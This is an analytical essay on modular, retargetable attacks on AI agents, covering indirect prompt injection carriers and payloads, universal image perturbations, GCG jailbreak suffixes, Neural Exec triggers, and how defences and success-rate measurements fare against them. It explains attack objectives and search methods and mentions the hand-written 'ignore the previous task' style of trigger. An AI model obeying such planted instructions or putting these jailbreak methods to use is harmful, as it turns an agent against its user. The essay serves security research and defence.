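# Modular, retargetable attacks on AI agents: why they are harder to defend against than fixed ones

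## Carriers, payloads and what it means to retarget an attack

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as email, files, a web browser or a code shell, usually for one person who has asked for something in plain words. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the agent is likely to read, such as a web page, an email or a shared file, and hopes the agent will carry them out. The attacker never talks to the agent. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it against Bing's chatbot and code-completion tools. Criminals have since started using it. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails written to manipulate both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant.

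Many of these attacks combine a carrier, which makes the model obey text it should treat as data, with a payload, which states what the attacker wants done. If one carrier works with many payloads, an attacker who has found it can change the goal without repeating the search. Such modular, or retargetable, attacks are plausibly harder to defend against than fixed ones, but this is not obvious, because a reused carrier also gives defenders something constant to target.

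### Why planted text can act as an instruction

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent works in a loop. The agent receives a system prompt from its developer and a request from its user. The model then writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments. Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result to the model's context, which is all the text the model works from when it produces its next output, and the loop repeats. The developer's and user's words count as trusted and the tool results do not, but all of them sit in the same context.

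Before the model processes any of this, software joins it into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models operate on. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that only special markers in that sequence distinguish system instructions, user requests and tool output. The same attention mechanism handles every part. Gupta and Tembey (2026) write in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* that current models have no hard architectural boundary between instructions and data.

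Older software can keep instructions separate from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which attackers type database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection at its root with parameterised queries, which pass the form's contents to the database so that it can never execute them. Prompts have no equivalent, because the model only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never go away in the way SQL injection could. That judgement is about present designs. *ASIDE* (2025) found that a changed architecture separated instructions from data significantly better than the standard one, with similar usefulness and without any training aimed at safety, though it does not guarantee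 separation.

The markers have some effect because developers train models to give user text more authority than tool output. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested the limits of this training. They built small classifiers that use a model's internal activations to estimate which role the model assigns to a piece of text. The classifiers largely identified text that sounds like a user as user text, even where the marker labelled it as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

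If that account is right, it suggests why one carrier might serve many payloads. The carrier would work by changing where the text around it appears to come from, which has little to do with what the text asks for. Ye and colleagues also distinguish two ways a model can resist. It can identify where the text came from, in which case the wording should not matter, or it can match the text to attacks from its training, which helps only against similar attacks.

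Some injections have no carrier in this sense. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes a wider family of attacks in which the model mistakes the attacker's text for some other component of its context. Instruction injection is the best-known member of this family.

### One message, built two ways

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's unread mail, and one message, which looks like a delivery notice, comes from an attacker. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) identifies three parties in a typical injection, all present here: a user with a legitimate task, an agent acting for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The outside source has no authority to direct anything. The attacker wants the assistant to forward the user's latest invoice to an outside address (goal A).

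In a fixed attack, the attacker tries variants of a whole passage until the assistant forwards the invoice. The search keeps any word that helps achieve that goal, so the words that make the assistant obey are not separate from the words that state the request. When the attacker later wants a calendar entry deleted instead, changing a few words stops the passage from working, and the attacker has to start the search over.

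In the modular version, the attacker tests each candidate wording with several different goals and keeps what works across them. The goal itself goes into a slot, in plain language:

```
Fixed:    [delivery notice] [PASSAGE FOUND FOR GOAL A]

Modular:  [delivery notice] [CARRIER, PART 1] {PAYLOAD} [CARRIER, PART 2]
```

Moving from goal A to goal B now means writing one new sentence.

How much effort a modular attack saves depends on how many goals the attacker has. Suppose a search for a fixed attack takes effort F, a search for a carrier takes M, and writing a payload takes w. Then n goals take nF with fixed attacks and M + nw with a modular one, so the modular attack takes less effort once n exceeds M/(F − w). M is probably larger than F, since the carrier's wording has to satisfy more conditions, so an attacker with a single goal gains nothing from modularity. If M is five times F and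 payloads take almost no effort to write, the attacker needs six goals to come out ahead.

A slot can also be outside the message. Greshake and colleagues described staged injections, in which a short planted text tells the model to fetch a longer payload from elsewhere. An attacker who controls that source could change the goal after the message has arrived.

Retargetability comes in degrees, because some payloads are harder to deliver than others. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, reported results by goal in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025. The five goals ranged from sending a harmless email to a chain of steps that copied the user's largest files out, deleted the originals and sent a ransom note. The average success rate was 57%, with some goals well above it and others markedly below. A carrier said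 to "work with any payload" has only been shown to work with the payloads tested, so it matters whether those were single steps or long chains.

Papers use different terms for these parts. Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024), in *Neural Exec*, call the carrier an "execution trigger", and Hofer and colleagues describe a prefix and suffix around the attacker's goal. Wang and colleagues use "payload" for the whole injected string, including the carrier. Software security has long made the same distinction between an exploit, which gets an attacker's code to run, and the payload, which is the code itself.

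### Four kinds of reach behind the word "universal"

Papers in this field often call an attack universal, but the term is unclear unless it specifies what the attack is universal over. An attack's success depends on the payload, the user's task, the page, screen or document containing the planted text, and the model. An attack can keep working when one of these changes and fail when another does.

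The modular email above has reach over payloads. This is part of what Pasquini and colleagues mean by "universal", since they define a universal trigger as one that works for any prompt and any payload.

Reach over user tasks is different, and Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models*, show how easily the two get confused. An attacker who plants text in a document does not know whether the user will ask for a summary or a grammar check, so they searched for an injected string S that works regardless:

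$$\min_{S} \sum_{n}\sum_{m} J_{R^{T}_{n,m}}\big(LM(I_n \oplus D_m \oplus S)\big)$$

Here, I stands for the user's instructions, D for the external data and LM for the model, ⊕ joins pieces of text, and J measures how far the model's response is from R, the response the attacker wants. The sums run over instructions and data but not over attacker goals, because the attacker picks a goal before optimising. The resulting string is universal across instructions and data, but it is still a fixed attack because it is optimised for one goal. With five training examples, the method reached an average success rate of about 50% across datasets and types of objective, on a Llama 2 model that is now several generations old.

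An attack hidden in an image can keep working when its surroundings change. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) altered small patches of a screen so that an agent taking a screenshot would output a harmful program. The patches still worked with user prompts and screen layouts that were not used to make them. But each patch is optimised for one predefined program, so an attacker who wants a different program needs a new patch.

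An attack can work across many tasks and domains but lack transferability, the usual term for reach across models. Hofer and colleagues found that their "task-universal" injections worked on unseen tasks and in unfamiliar domains, but injections tuned on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

An attack is retargetable only if it works with different payloads. Other kinds of reach make it dependable or widely usable, which may well matter more to a particular victim, but they don't let the attacker change its goal.

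Published results often vary several of these things together. In the universal version of their gradient-based attack, Hofer and colleagues optimise one shared prefix and suffix over a batch in which user tasks, contexts and attacker goals all differ. A good average over that batch shows that the carrier has some reach of each kind, but not how much. The same problem affects a large public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran on 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports universal strategies that transferred across 21 of 41 scenarios and several model families. Each scenario had its own user task, injection point and harmful action, so moving a strategy between scenarios changed the payload, task and surroundings at once.

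### What a success rate counts

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. This definition can produce very different numbers.

An attack's measured success rate depends on how researchers define success and which attempts they count. Hofer and colleagues inspect the state of a simulated environment after the attack to see, for example, whether an email was sent. Dziemian and colleagues usually also required the agent to hide the harmful action from the user in its final reply. Their competition logged 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts, about 3%, with rates for individual models between 0.5% and 8.5%. Those attempts include early failures by people who were still learning what worked, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how well a skilled attacker's best string would do.

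Repeating an attack can also raise its success rate. When CAISI tried each of its five goals 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each try had independently had a 57% chance of success, success within 25 tries would have been almost certain, so the shortfall means that some cases resist however often the attack is repeated. VentureBeat reported a similar pattern from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. A single ASR for the model would hide most of these differences between cases, environments and numbers of attempts.

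ASR also differs from the detection rate, which is how often a detector (a separate rule set or classifier) flags an injection. Gupta and Tembey compared detectors that read a model's internal state, scoring each by the probability that it ranks a random attack above a random harmless input (0.5 is chance). On a Qwen model, one detector scored 0.898 on attacks that had failed but only 0.637 on attacks that had succeeded. Another, which tracks the model's attention, scored 0.691 on failed attacks and 0.949 on successful ones. The first detector's overall rate mostly reflects attacks that would have done no harm.

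The choice of attack strings may matter most. A static evaluation uses strings fixed before the defence existed, while in an adaptive attack the attacker revises them against the defence under test. CAISI measured the gap on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the simulated office of AgentDojo, a public test suite for agents. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers then developed new attacks against the same model on one set of user tasks and tested them on held-out tasks, where the best succeeded 81% of the time.

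Models have improved since. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the company Gray Swan. Evaluation methods have changed more slowly. Wang and colleagues counted 14 attack papers out of 37 that search for strings automatically, while defences and benchmarks still relied mainly on hand-written templates.

### Harder for which defence, and at what cost?

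Suppose that the email provider in the example blocks messages that resemble known attacks. If its filter responds to the payload, such as phrases about forwarding invoices, modularity helps the attacker, who can evade the filter by writing a new sentence with effort w. If it responds to the carrier, every payload fails at once because they all depend on it, and the attacker must spend effort M again. When the filter is a trained classifier, the defender may not know which part it responds to, and a static test that never swaps payloads will not reveal this.

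Blocking a carrier hurts an attacker more when the carrier is hard to replace. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attack can be worded in endlessly many ways. This objection is strong when the carrier is ordinary prose that anyone can rephrase. It is weaker when the carrier came from a long automated search and stops working if a few tokens change, unless the attacker can easily run the search again.

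Other defences don't depend on an attack's wording. David C prefers fixed limits outside the model, and cites the principle that a model processing a party's text should have only that party's privileges. Under such a rule, an assistant could not send mail while reading a stranger's message, so goal A would fail with any carrier. Retargeting could still help the attacker somewhat, because they could look for a goal within the limits, such as producing a summary that leaves out an urgent message. The defender would then have to deal with the harmful actions that the limits still allow, but a better carrier would not add to them.

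## One perturbation for many inputs: images and jailbreak suffixes

If a defender blocks one carrier, the attacker only has to find another. Researchers measured this in image classifiers, which have a simpler form of the same weakness, well before there were agents to attack.

An image classifier is a neural network that gives a picture one label from a fixed list. An adversarial perturbation is noise, usually too faint for a person to notice, that an attacker adds to a picture to make the network change its label. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first showing that such noise exists. Each early perturbation was computed for a single picture, so the attacker had to repeat the whole optimisation for every new picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*,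 asked whether one perturbation could fool the network on nearly all pictures.

### One perturbation for most pictures

Write v for the perturbation, x for a picture drawn from the natural images μ, and k̂(x) for the label the network gives it. The perturbation has to satisfy two conditions:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\big(\hat{k}(x+v)\neq\hat{k}(x)\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

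The bound ξ limits the size of v. In the version reported below, v may change each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The fooling rate is the share of pictures whose label v changes, and it must be at least 1 − δ.

The search starts with v at zero and goes through a sample of pictures one at a time, skipping any whose label v already changes. For each of the others, it computes the smallest extra push that takes the picture, with v already added, across the network's decision boundary, which is the border in the space of possible images where the label switches. It adds that push to v, then reduces v to the permitted size if it has grown too large. The search repeats its passes through the sample until v changes the labels of the required share of pictures.

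Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran this on six networks with 10,000 pictures from ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 classes, and tested the resulting perturbations on 50,000 other pictures. Each row of the table shows one perturbation's fooling rate on each network.

| Made on | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | VGG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | **93.3%** | 47.7% | 48.0% | 39.9% | 39.9% | 74.0% |
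| GoogLeNet | 43.8% | **78.9%** | 45.5% | 39.2% | 39.8% | 46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 46.3% | 50.5% | **84.0%** | 47.0% | 45.5% | 46.3% |
| VGG-16 | 55.8% | 56.5% | 63.4% | **78.3%** | 73.1% | 63.4% |
| VGG-19 | 57.2% | 53.6% | 58.0% | 73.5% | **77.8%** | 64.0% |
| VGG-F | 71.8% | 48.4% | 47.4% | 42.1% | 42.1% | **93.7%** |

On average, a perturbation changed 84% of labels on the network it was computed for and 52% on the others. The perturbation for VGG-16 fooled GoogLeNet on 56.5% of pictures, but the one for GoogLeNet fooled VGG-16 on only 39.2%. Even a perturbation computed from just 500 pictures, one for every two classes, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new pictures.

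### What a defender gains by knowing the perturbation

A defender who tries to recognise universal perturbations has many to look for. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues got a different one each time they shuffled the order of the sample and reran the search. They compared five of these for GoogLeNet by normalised inner product, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, and no pair scored above 0.1. A filter that stored one of the five would therefore find little similarity to the other four. The five looked alike to the eye, though, so a detector that learned their common pattern might do better.

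The other option is to train the network to ignore the perturbation, but this helped only a little. The team computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F, then trained the network for five more passes, adding one of the ten to about half of the pictures. When they ran the search again on the retrained network, the new perturbation changed 76.2% of labels, down from 93.7%. A second round with ten new perturbations ended at 80.0%, and further rounds never got below 76.2%. Error on clean pictures also rose slightly.

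Testing the retrained network only on the ten old perturbations would have shown how well it coped with those ten, which is roughly what a static evaluation of a filter for agents measures. The 76% figure applies to an attacker who can rerun the search. Retraining did force the attacker to spend the effort M again, but here M was only one more run of the same algorithm.

### Why one direction works on so many pictures

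Random noise of the same size does far less damage. On CaffeNet, random noise changed 10% of labels, while a universal perturbation of the same overall length changed 85%. If the decision boundaries near different pictures faced in unrelated directions, the best universal perturbation would have to be about as long as random noise to have the same effect, which is at least ten times longer than the perturbation actually found.

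Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore measured which way the boundaries face. For each picture, they computed the smallest perturbation that changes its label, which is perpendicular to the nearby boundary. Across many pictures, a small number of directions accounted for most of these perturbations. A random vector built from the top 100 directions fooled nearly 38% of new pictures, about four times as many as random noise. The full search does better because it picks the best direction in that space instead of a random one.

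They offer this as a partial explanation, and it seems to fit the defence results. A 100-dimensional space can hold many nearly perpendicular vectors, so a defender who blocks one of them has removed very little. The region of weakness stays the same from one attack to the next, and each perturbation is just a sample from it. This weakens the argument that a reused carrier gives defenders a fixed target, at least for attackers who can easily draw another sample.

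### Causing an error and causing a chosen result

None of these perturbations has a payload, because the attacker gets a wrong label but does not choose which one. On GoogLeNet, most pictures ended up with one of a few "dominant" labels. These labels emerged from the search, probably because they cover large regions of the image space.

Making a network output a chosen label is harder than causing any error, especially when the attacker has no access to the network. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) fitted perturbations to individual pictures on each of five networks and tested them on the other four. Between 61% and 95% of the pictures made with their optimisation method also caused another network to give a wrong label, but almost none produced the label the attacker had chosen. When they optimised against several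 networks at once, a large share of the pictures kept their chosen label. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes an entry whose untargeted attack transferred at close to 90% or more to many undefended networks, while its targeted attack did not transfer well.

The gap between causing any error and causing a chosen one is wider for an agent than for a classifier. A classifier with 1,000 labels has 999 wrong answers, and any of them is enough for an attacker who only wants a mistake. An email assistant can fail in countless ways, but hardly any of them involve forwarding the latest invoice to the address the attacker wants.

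*Attention Hijacking* (2026) describes an image perturbation that steers a vision-language model towards a response the attacker has chosen, even when the user asks questions that weren't used in the optimisation. The perturbation can also stop a model from ending its answer, which makes the model more expensive to use. Some attackers only want disruption, so causing an error is enough for them.

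### A suffix that works with many requests

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a model to answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) left the request unchanged and appended a short suffix of mostly meaningless text. The suffix is a carrier and the request is its payload.

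To search for a suffix, they needed a score that made sense for any request. They chose the probability that the model opens its reply by agreeing and restating what the user asked for. Their reasoning was that a model which has begun to comply will usually carry on. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) gives the objective as an average over a training set of requests, which in slightly simplified notation is

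$$\mathcal{L}(z) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{X}} \log p\big(y(x)\mid \Phi(x,z)\big)$$

Here z is the suffix, x a request, Φ(x, z) the prompt that contains both, and y(x) the agreeable opening for that request. A lower value means the model is more likely to begin with the agreeable opening across the whole set of requests. Liu, Yu and colleagues' attack averaged over user tasks with the attacker's goal held fixed, whereas this one averages over the requests themselves, so the suffix has to work with many payloads.

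The search is awkward for text because a token cannot change by a small amount the way a pixel can. At each step, Zou and colleagues' method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacements for each token in the suffix are promising. It then computes the real score of a few hundred single-token swaps and keeps the best. To find a universal suffix, GCG starts with one request and adds another only once the current suffix works on all the earlier ones. The image search similarly builds up one perturbation from examples it does not yet fool.

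The suffixes usually worked on new requests to the models used in the search. A suffix optimised on 25 requests worked on 98% of 100 held-out requests for Vicuna-7B and on 84% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Separate searches for each request succeeded only 56% of the time on the Llama model, so training on many requests seems to have helped the search find effective suffixes, as well as making them work on new requests.

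Some suffixes also worked on commercial models that the team could not inspect. Across 388 requests, a suffix made on open models from the Vicuna and Guanaco families succeeded 47.4% of the time on GPT-3.5, 29.1% on GPT-4, 37.6% on Claude 1 and 1.8% on Claude 2. Counting a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked raised the rate to 86.6% for GPT-3.5 and 46.9% for GPT-4, but only to 2.1% for Claude 2. All of these models are long out of date, and the team told the developers about the attack before publishing it.

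When some requests failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each one, and nearly all of them then succeeded. The effort w of writing a payload was therefore slightly above zero, but still tiny compared with the effort of the search.

### How much the search costs

By the earlier formula, a modular attack takes less effort than separate fixed attacks once the number of goals exceeds M/(F − w). Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) note in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* that optimising over n requests takes as much computation as n separate searches. A suffix trained on 25 requests would therefore start to save computation after about 25 goals.

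Finding a suffix that works on many requests can take much less compute than that. Ben-Tov and colleagues made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each optimised on a single request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests and the best on 20–60%. They also compared ten single-request suffixes with one suffix trained on all ten requests, using equal compute. In five of nine comparisons (three runs on each of three models), at least one single-request suffix beat the joint one. An attacker could make a batch of fixed attacks, test them on other goals and keep any that turn out to be modular.

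Optimising a suffix for longer may even make it transfer less well. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that, on Mistral-7B, suffixes that scored poorly on their own request transferred better to other requests, with a success rate of 71.3% for the group whose loss stayed at 1.5 or above. It suggests that a long search fits the suffix to the exact wording of one request. Zou and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in transfer between models, where success on models not used in the search rose during the first half of the optimisation and then started to fall.

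### Doubts about transfer between models

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) contradicts the impression many people took from the 2023 results that one suffix would break almost any model. Meade, Patel and Reddy repeated the recipe and tested the suffixes on 13 open models, measuring the increase over the success rate without a suffix. The average increase was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β. Suffixes did not even transfer reliably between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-Chat.

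They found that the models split by training method. Models whose developers had used preference optimisation, which trains on judgements of better and worse answers, resisted nearly everything. Models that had learned only from examples of good answers were easy to break, even where they refused plain harmful requests. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, suffixes optimised directly on the model raised the success rate by only 4 percentage points on average. That is hard to reconcile with the 84% success rate that Zou and colleagues reported for the 7B version. The difference may come partly from more varied requests and the use of a trained classifier as the judge, and partly from luck, since GCG results vary a lot between runs.

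Meade and colleagues did reproduce the transfer to GPT-3.5, and they never claimed that transferable suffixes can't exist. The 2025 published version has a more cautious title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. Their most useful result for retargetability is that most suffixes optimised on the easier models also worked on new requests from five other domains, even though transfer between models mostly failed in the same study.

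Later work suggests that success depends heavily on which model receives the suffix. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) optimised strings on five open models and tried each string on the other four, placing it both before and after the request. Strings optimised on other models broke Vicuna on 52–73% of requests but Llama-2 on at most 1%. Zou and colleagues had already suspected a related effect, because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers and attacks in computer vision transfer better between a network and a copy distilled from it. Their results on GPT-3.5 may therefore overstate transfer between unrelated models. *SlotGCG* (2026), which spreads the optimised tokens through the prompt rather than putting them all at the end, provides some evidence on the other side. It reports transfer at least as good as that of the original suffixes, although it also uses Vicuna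 as the source model.

Even a modest update can break old suffixes. *Snare* (2026) reports that they transfer much less between a base model and a version of it adapted with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Such an update can help a developer disable a published suffix, but the result gives little evidence about whether the updated model would resist a new suffix optimised on it. The retrained image network is a reason not to assume that a model that resists old attacks will also resist new ones.

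### What the suffix does inside the model

One explanation for why a suffix works on many requests involves the model's "refusal direction", which researchers find by averaging the internal activations for harmful requests and subtracting the average for harmless ones. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) made 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on four models and tested which properties predicted success on other requests. On three of the models, the strongest predictor was how far the suffix pushed the activations away from the refusal direction. On the fourth, Vicuna, how strongly the request itself pointed towards refusal mattered more.

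The similarity in meaning between the old request and the new one only weakly predicted whether the suffix would work on the new one. If a suffix worked by fitting the content of its request, we would expect it to work much better on closely related requests. The result supports treating the suffix (the carrier) and the request (the payload) as separate parts, although the payload still matters because some requests are harder to jailbreak than others.

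Ben-Tov and colleagues studied how the suffix gains this influence. The prompt ends with a few template tokens that mark the start of the model's turn. Information from the earlier text that the model needs for its reply must reach these tokens through attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. The researchers blocked attention along one route at a time in 1,000 successful jailbreaks. Blocking the route from the suffix to the template tokens consistently made the attacks fail, while blocking other routes did so only occasionally.

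They then tested the reverse by copying the attention output at the template tokens from a successful attack into a failed attack on the same request. Across 300 such pairs, most of the failed attacks started to work. So this short route appears to be necessary and largely sufficient for an attack to work.

To measure how much of the route the suffix takes up, they used a dominance score. Let Y be the total attention output at the last template token in some layer, and Yᵢ the part that comes from token i. The dominance of a stretch of text T is

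$$D_T = \frac{\big\langle \sum_{i\in T} Y_i,\; Y\big\rangle}{\|Y\|^2}$$

The scores of all tokens add up to 1, so D behaves like a share of the total, though a single part can be negative. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other suffixes, including jailbreak instructions written by hand, and the contribution of the harmful request itself almost disappeared.

More universal suffixes dominated more strongly. Across 350 suffixes, dominance in layer 20 had a moderate rank correlation of 0.55 with the share of requests that a suffix broke. The pattern also held among attempts that the model refused, so it is not just a by-product of success. Adding a term to the GCG objective that rewards attention to the suffix raised the average share of requests broken from 11% to 21% on Gemma 2 and from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1, but only from 35% to 39% on Qwen 2.5. These gains make it more likely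 that dominance is a cause of universality.

Their mitigation builds on this finding by scaling down the strongest 1% of contributions from the user's text to the template tokens to a tenth of their original strength. This needs no training and no knowledge of where a suffix begins. The table gives scores in per cent before and after the mitigation. AlpacaEval tests how well a model follows open-ended instructions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

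| Model | GCG attack success | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0 → 9.3 | 65.6 → 63.4 | 56.7 → 55.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60.0 → 16.3 | 35.2 → 34.2 | 57.5 → 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0 → 23.7 | 54.3 → 52.7 | 67.3 → 66.7 |

A loss of one or two points is small compared with such a drop. This is also the best case so far for treating a reused carrier as a fixed target, because the defence acts on a property that strong suffixes share, not on their wording. But the test used suffixes that the team had optimised on the unprotected models. Nobody reran the search with the mitigation in place, and rerunning the search is what brought the attack on the retrained image network back up to 76%.

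Attackers may also have other ways to jailbreak a model. Eddoubi and colleagues put the optimised string before the request, and the jailbreak worked even though attention in most layers stayed mainly on the request. They measured attention from the words of the reply rather than from the template tokens, so this does not directly contradict Ben-Tov and colleagues. But it suggests that dominance just before the reply may be typical of suffixes in particular.

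### From refusals to tool calls

In a jailbreak, the payload comes from the user, whose text the model is supposed to follow, so the carrier only has to overcome a refusal. The payload of an indirect prompt injection comes from someone with no authority, so the carrier has to make the model treat it as an instruction. Pushing the model away from refusal would not help much with that, because the payload may be a request the model wouldn't normally refuse, such as forwarding an email.

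The attention explanation carries over better to prompt injection. *Attention Tracker* (2024) found that when an injection succeeds, attention at the last token moves from the original instruction to the injected one. This differs from a GCG suffix, which draws attention to itself rather than to the attacker's instruction. The original tests used single-turn datasets, and *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) was the first to evaluate the method in a realistic agent setting.

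Some of the practical limits also carry over. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* that GCG suffixes look like gibberish, which existing defences easily detect. Hofer and colleagues used GCG on a small Qwen model to make injections for agents. These succeeded about 25–36% of the time on other Qwen models but less than 2% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

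A failed search is weak evidence of safety here too, because another search method may find a suffix that the first one missed. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) looked for a universal suffix against a Llama 3 model trained with SecAlign, a method for resisting prompt injections. Standard GCG had a 0% success rate, even with a larger budget. A variant called Checkpoint-GCG found a single suffix that worked on 75.3% of test prompts at the first attempt.

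The largest difference is in what the model has to produce. A jailbreak succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt at the request, in any words. An agent has to write a tool call with the right tool and the right arguments, and an invoice sent to a misspelt address is useless to the attacker. Zou and colleagues tested exact control by trying to make models reproduce given harmful strings, 16 tokens long on average, and succeeded on 88% of them with Vicuna and 57% with Llama-2. But each string needed its own search, so these were fixed attacks. In their universal attack, the target output changes with each request, but it covers only the opening phrase of the response. To control an agent's actions as broadly, a search would have to reward the model for carrying out each payload in full.

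## Neural Exec: a trigger trained to make a model run any instruction

Pasquini and colleagues explicitly divided prompt injections into a payload and its carrier, the execution trigger, and noted that researchers had given the trigger little attention. Attackers wrote triggers by hand, usually as some version of a request to ignore the previous task. The team instead trained theirs by optimisation, using a search whose reward depends on the model carrying out whole payloads. They called these triggers Neural Execs, after exec, the system call that replaces a process's running program with another.

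### What a universal trigger has to do

Let α be a payload and Υ(α) the same payload with the trigger wrapped around it. Σ stands for the rest of the prompt, meaning the user's task and the documents that go with it, and G for the output the model generates. A trigger is universal if

$$\forall\, \alpha\in A,\ \Sigma\in K:\qquad G\big(\Sigma(\Upsilon(\alpha))\big)\equiv G(\alpha)$$

where A is the set of all payloads and K the set of all prompts. Whatever the payload is and whatever the user has asked for, the output should match what the model would have produced if someone had typed in the payload alone. The sign ≡ means a loose match, so if the payload is a request for five famous paintings, any five will do. The user's own task also has to disappear from the output.

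It also limits what such a trigger can do. If the model would refuse the payload when a user asks directly, even a perfect trigger would produce a refusal. A Neural Exec therefore gives the attacker at most an ordinary user's control over the model, and the attacker also needs a jailbreak for anything the model refuses to do for users.

If the payload asks the email assistant to forward the latest invoice, the right comparison would be with what the assistant does when its own user makes the same request. The output of the payload alone is the wrong target for an agent, because the same request typed into an empty chat sends nothing without a mailbox.

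### Why the trigger does not depend on its payload

No search can check every payload, and a yes-or-no match gives an optimiser no hint about which way to move. Pasquini and colleagues therefore maximised an average probability:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\alpha,\,\Sigma,\,g}\Big[P\big(G(\alpha)\,\big|\,\Sigma(g\leftarrow\Upsilon(\alpha))\big)\Big]$$

Here g is a passage of harmless text, the arrow means the trigger and payload sit somewhere inside it, and P is the probability the model gives to its own direct answer to the payload. Neural Exec searches for triggers with an adapted version of GCG. Its objective covers the whole answer, unlike the one for jailbreak suffixes, but gives more weight to the early words.

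The payloads came from the roughly 50,000 instructions used to train Alpaca, an early open chat model. They ranged from simple questions to programming tasks, and the team dropped any that a model could answer in fewer than 150 characters. Earlier studies of hand-written injections had used two to five payloads. The team built the prompts from interchangeable parts, such as a system prompt, a task and some documents, which can be combined in about a million ways. The tasks included translating text, documenting code and answering a question from several sources.

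Training on varied payloads and prompts keeps the trigger from depending on any one payload. The search scores candidate triggers on a random batch of payloads and prompts, then draws another batch for the next step. A token that helps only with requests about paintings doesn't help when the next batch is about Roman numerals, so the search tends to drop it.

The correct output changes with every payload, and a trigger of 20 fixed tokens cannot store thousands of different answers. The model can work out what to produce only from the payload, so a trigger can do well on average only by making the model treat the payload as its instruction. The attack by Liu, Yu and colleagues kept one goal throughout the search, so its string could encode that goal.

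The variety of the instruction pool probably matters more than its size. A search usually ended after 150 to 250 steps, so unless the batches were very large, it never used most of the 50,000 instructions. The trigger was also trained only on ordinary requests with written answers, so it may not work on a different kind of payload, such as a long chain of tool calls.

### Results on four open models

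The team trained one trigger for each of four open models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and OpenChat 3.5. Each trigger had 15 tokens before the payload and 5 after it, and each search started from random tokens. The test compared the triggers with 12 hand-written ones from earlier research and blog posts, using 100 prompts and payloads not used in training.

The trained triggers succeeded 91% of the time on average, at least twice as often as the best hand-written one. The improvement was largest, at 500%, on OpenChat, which resisted the hand-written triggers well.

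The 91% includes partial successes, in which the model carried out both the payload and the user's task. Mixtral-8x7B, one of the four target models, judged the outputs, using instructions that the team had refined on 20 hand-checked examples. A lenient judge would presumably have raised the scores of both kinds of trigger, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the 91% itself.

The experiment did not include triggers trained for single payloads on the same models, so it gives no estimate of how M, the effort of finding a reusable carrier, compares with F, the effort of a fixed attack. The reusable triggers worked 91% of the time on average, so a trigger made for one payload could have done at most nine percentage points better on average.

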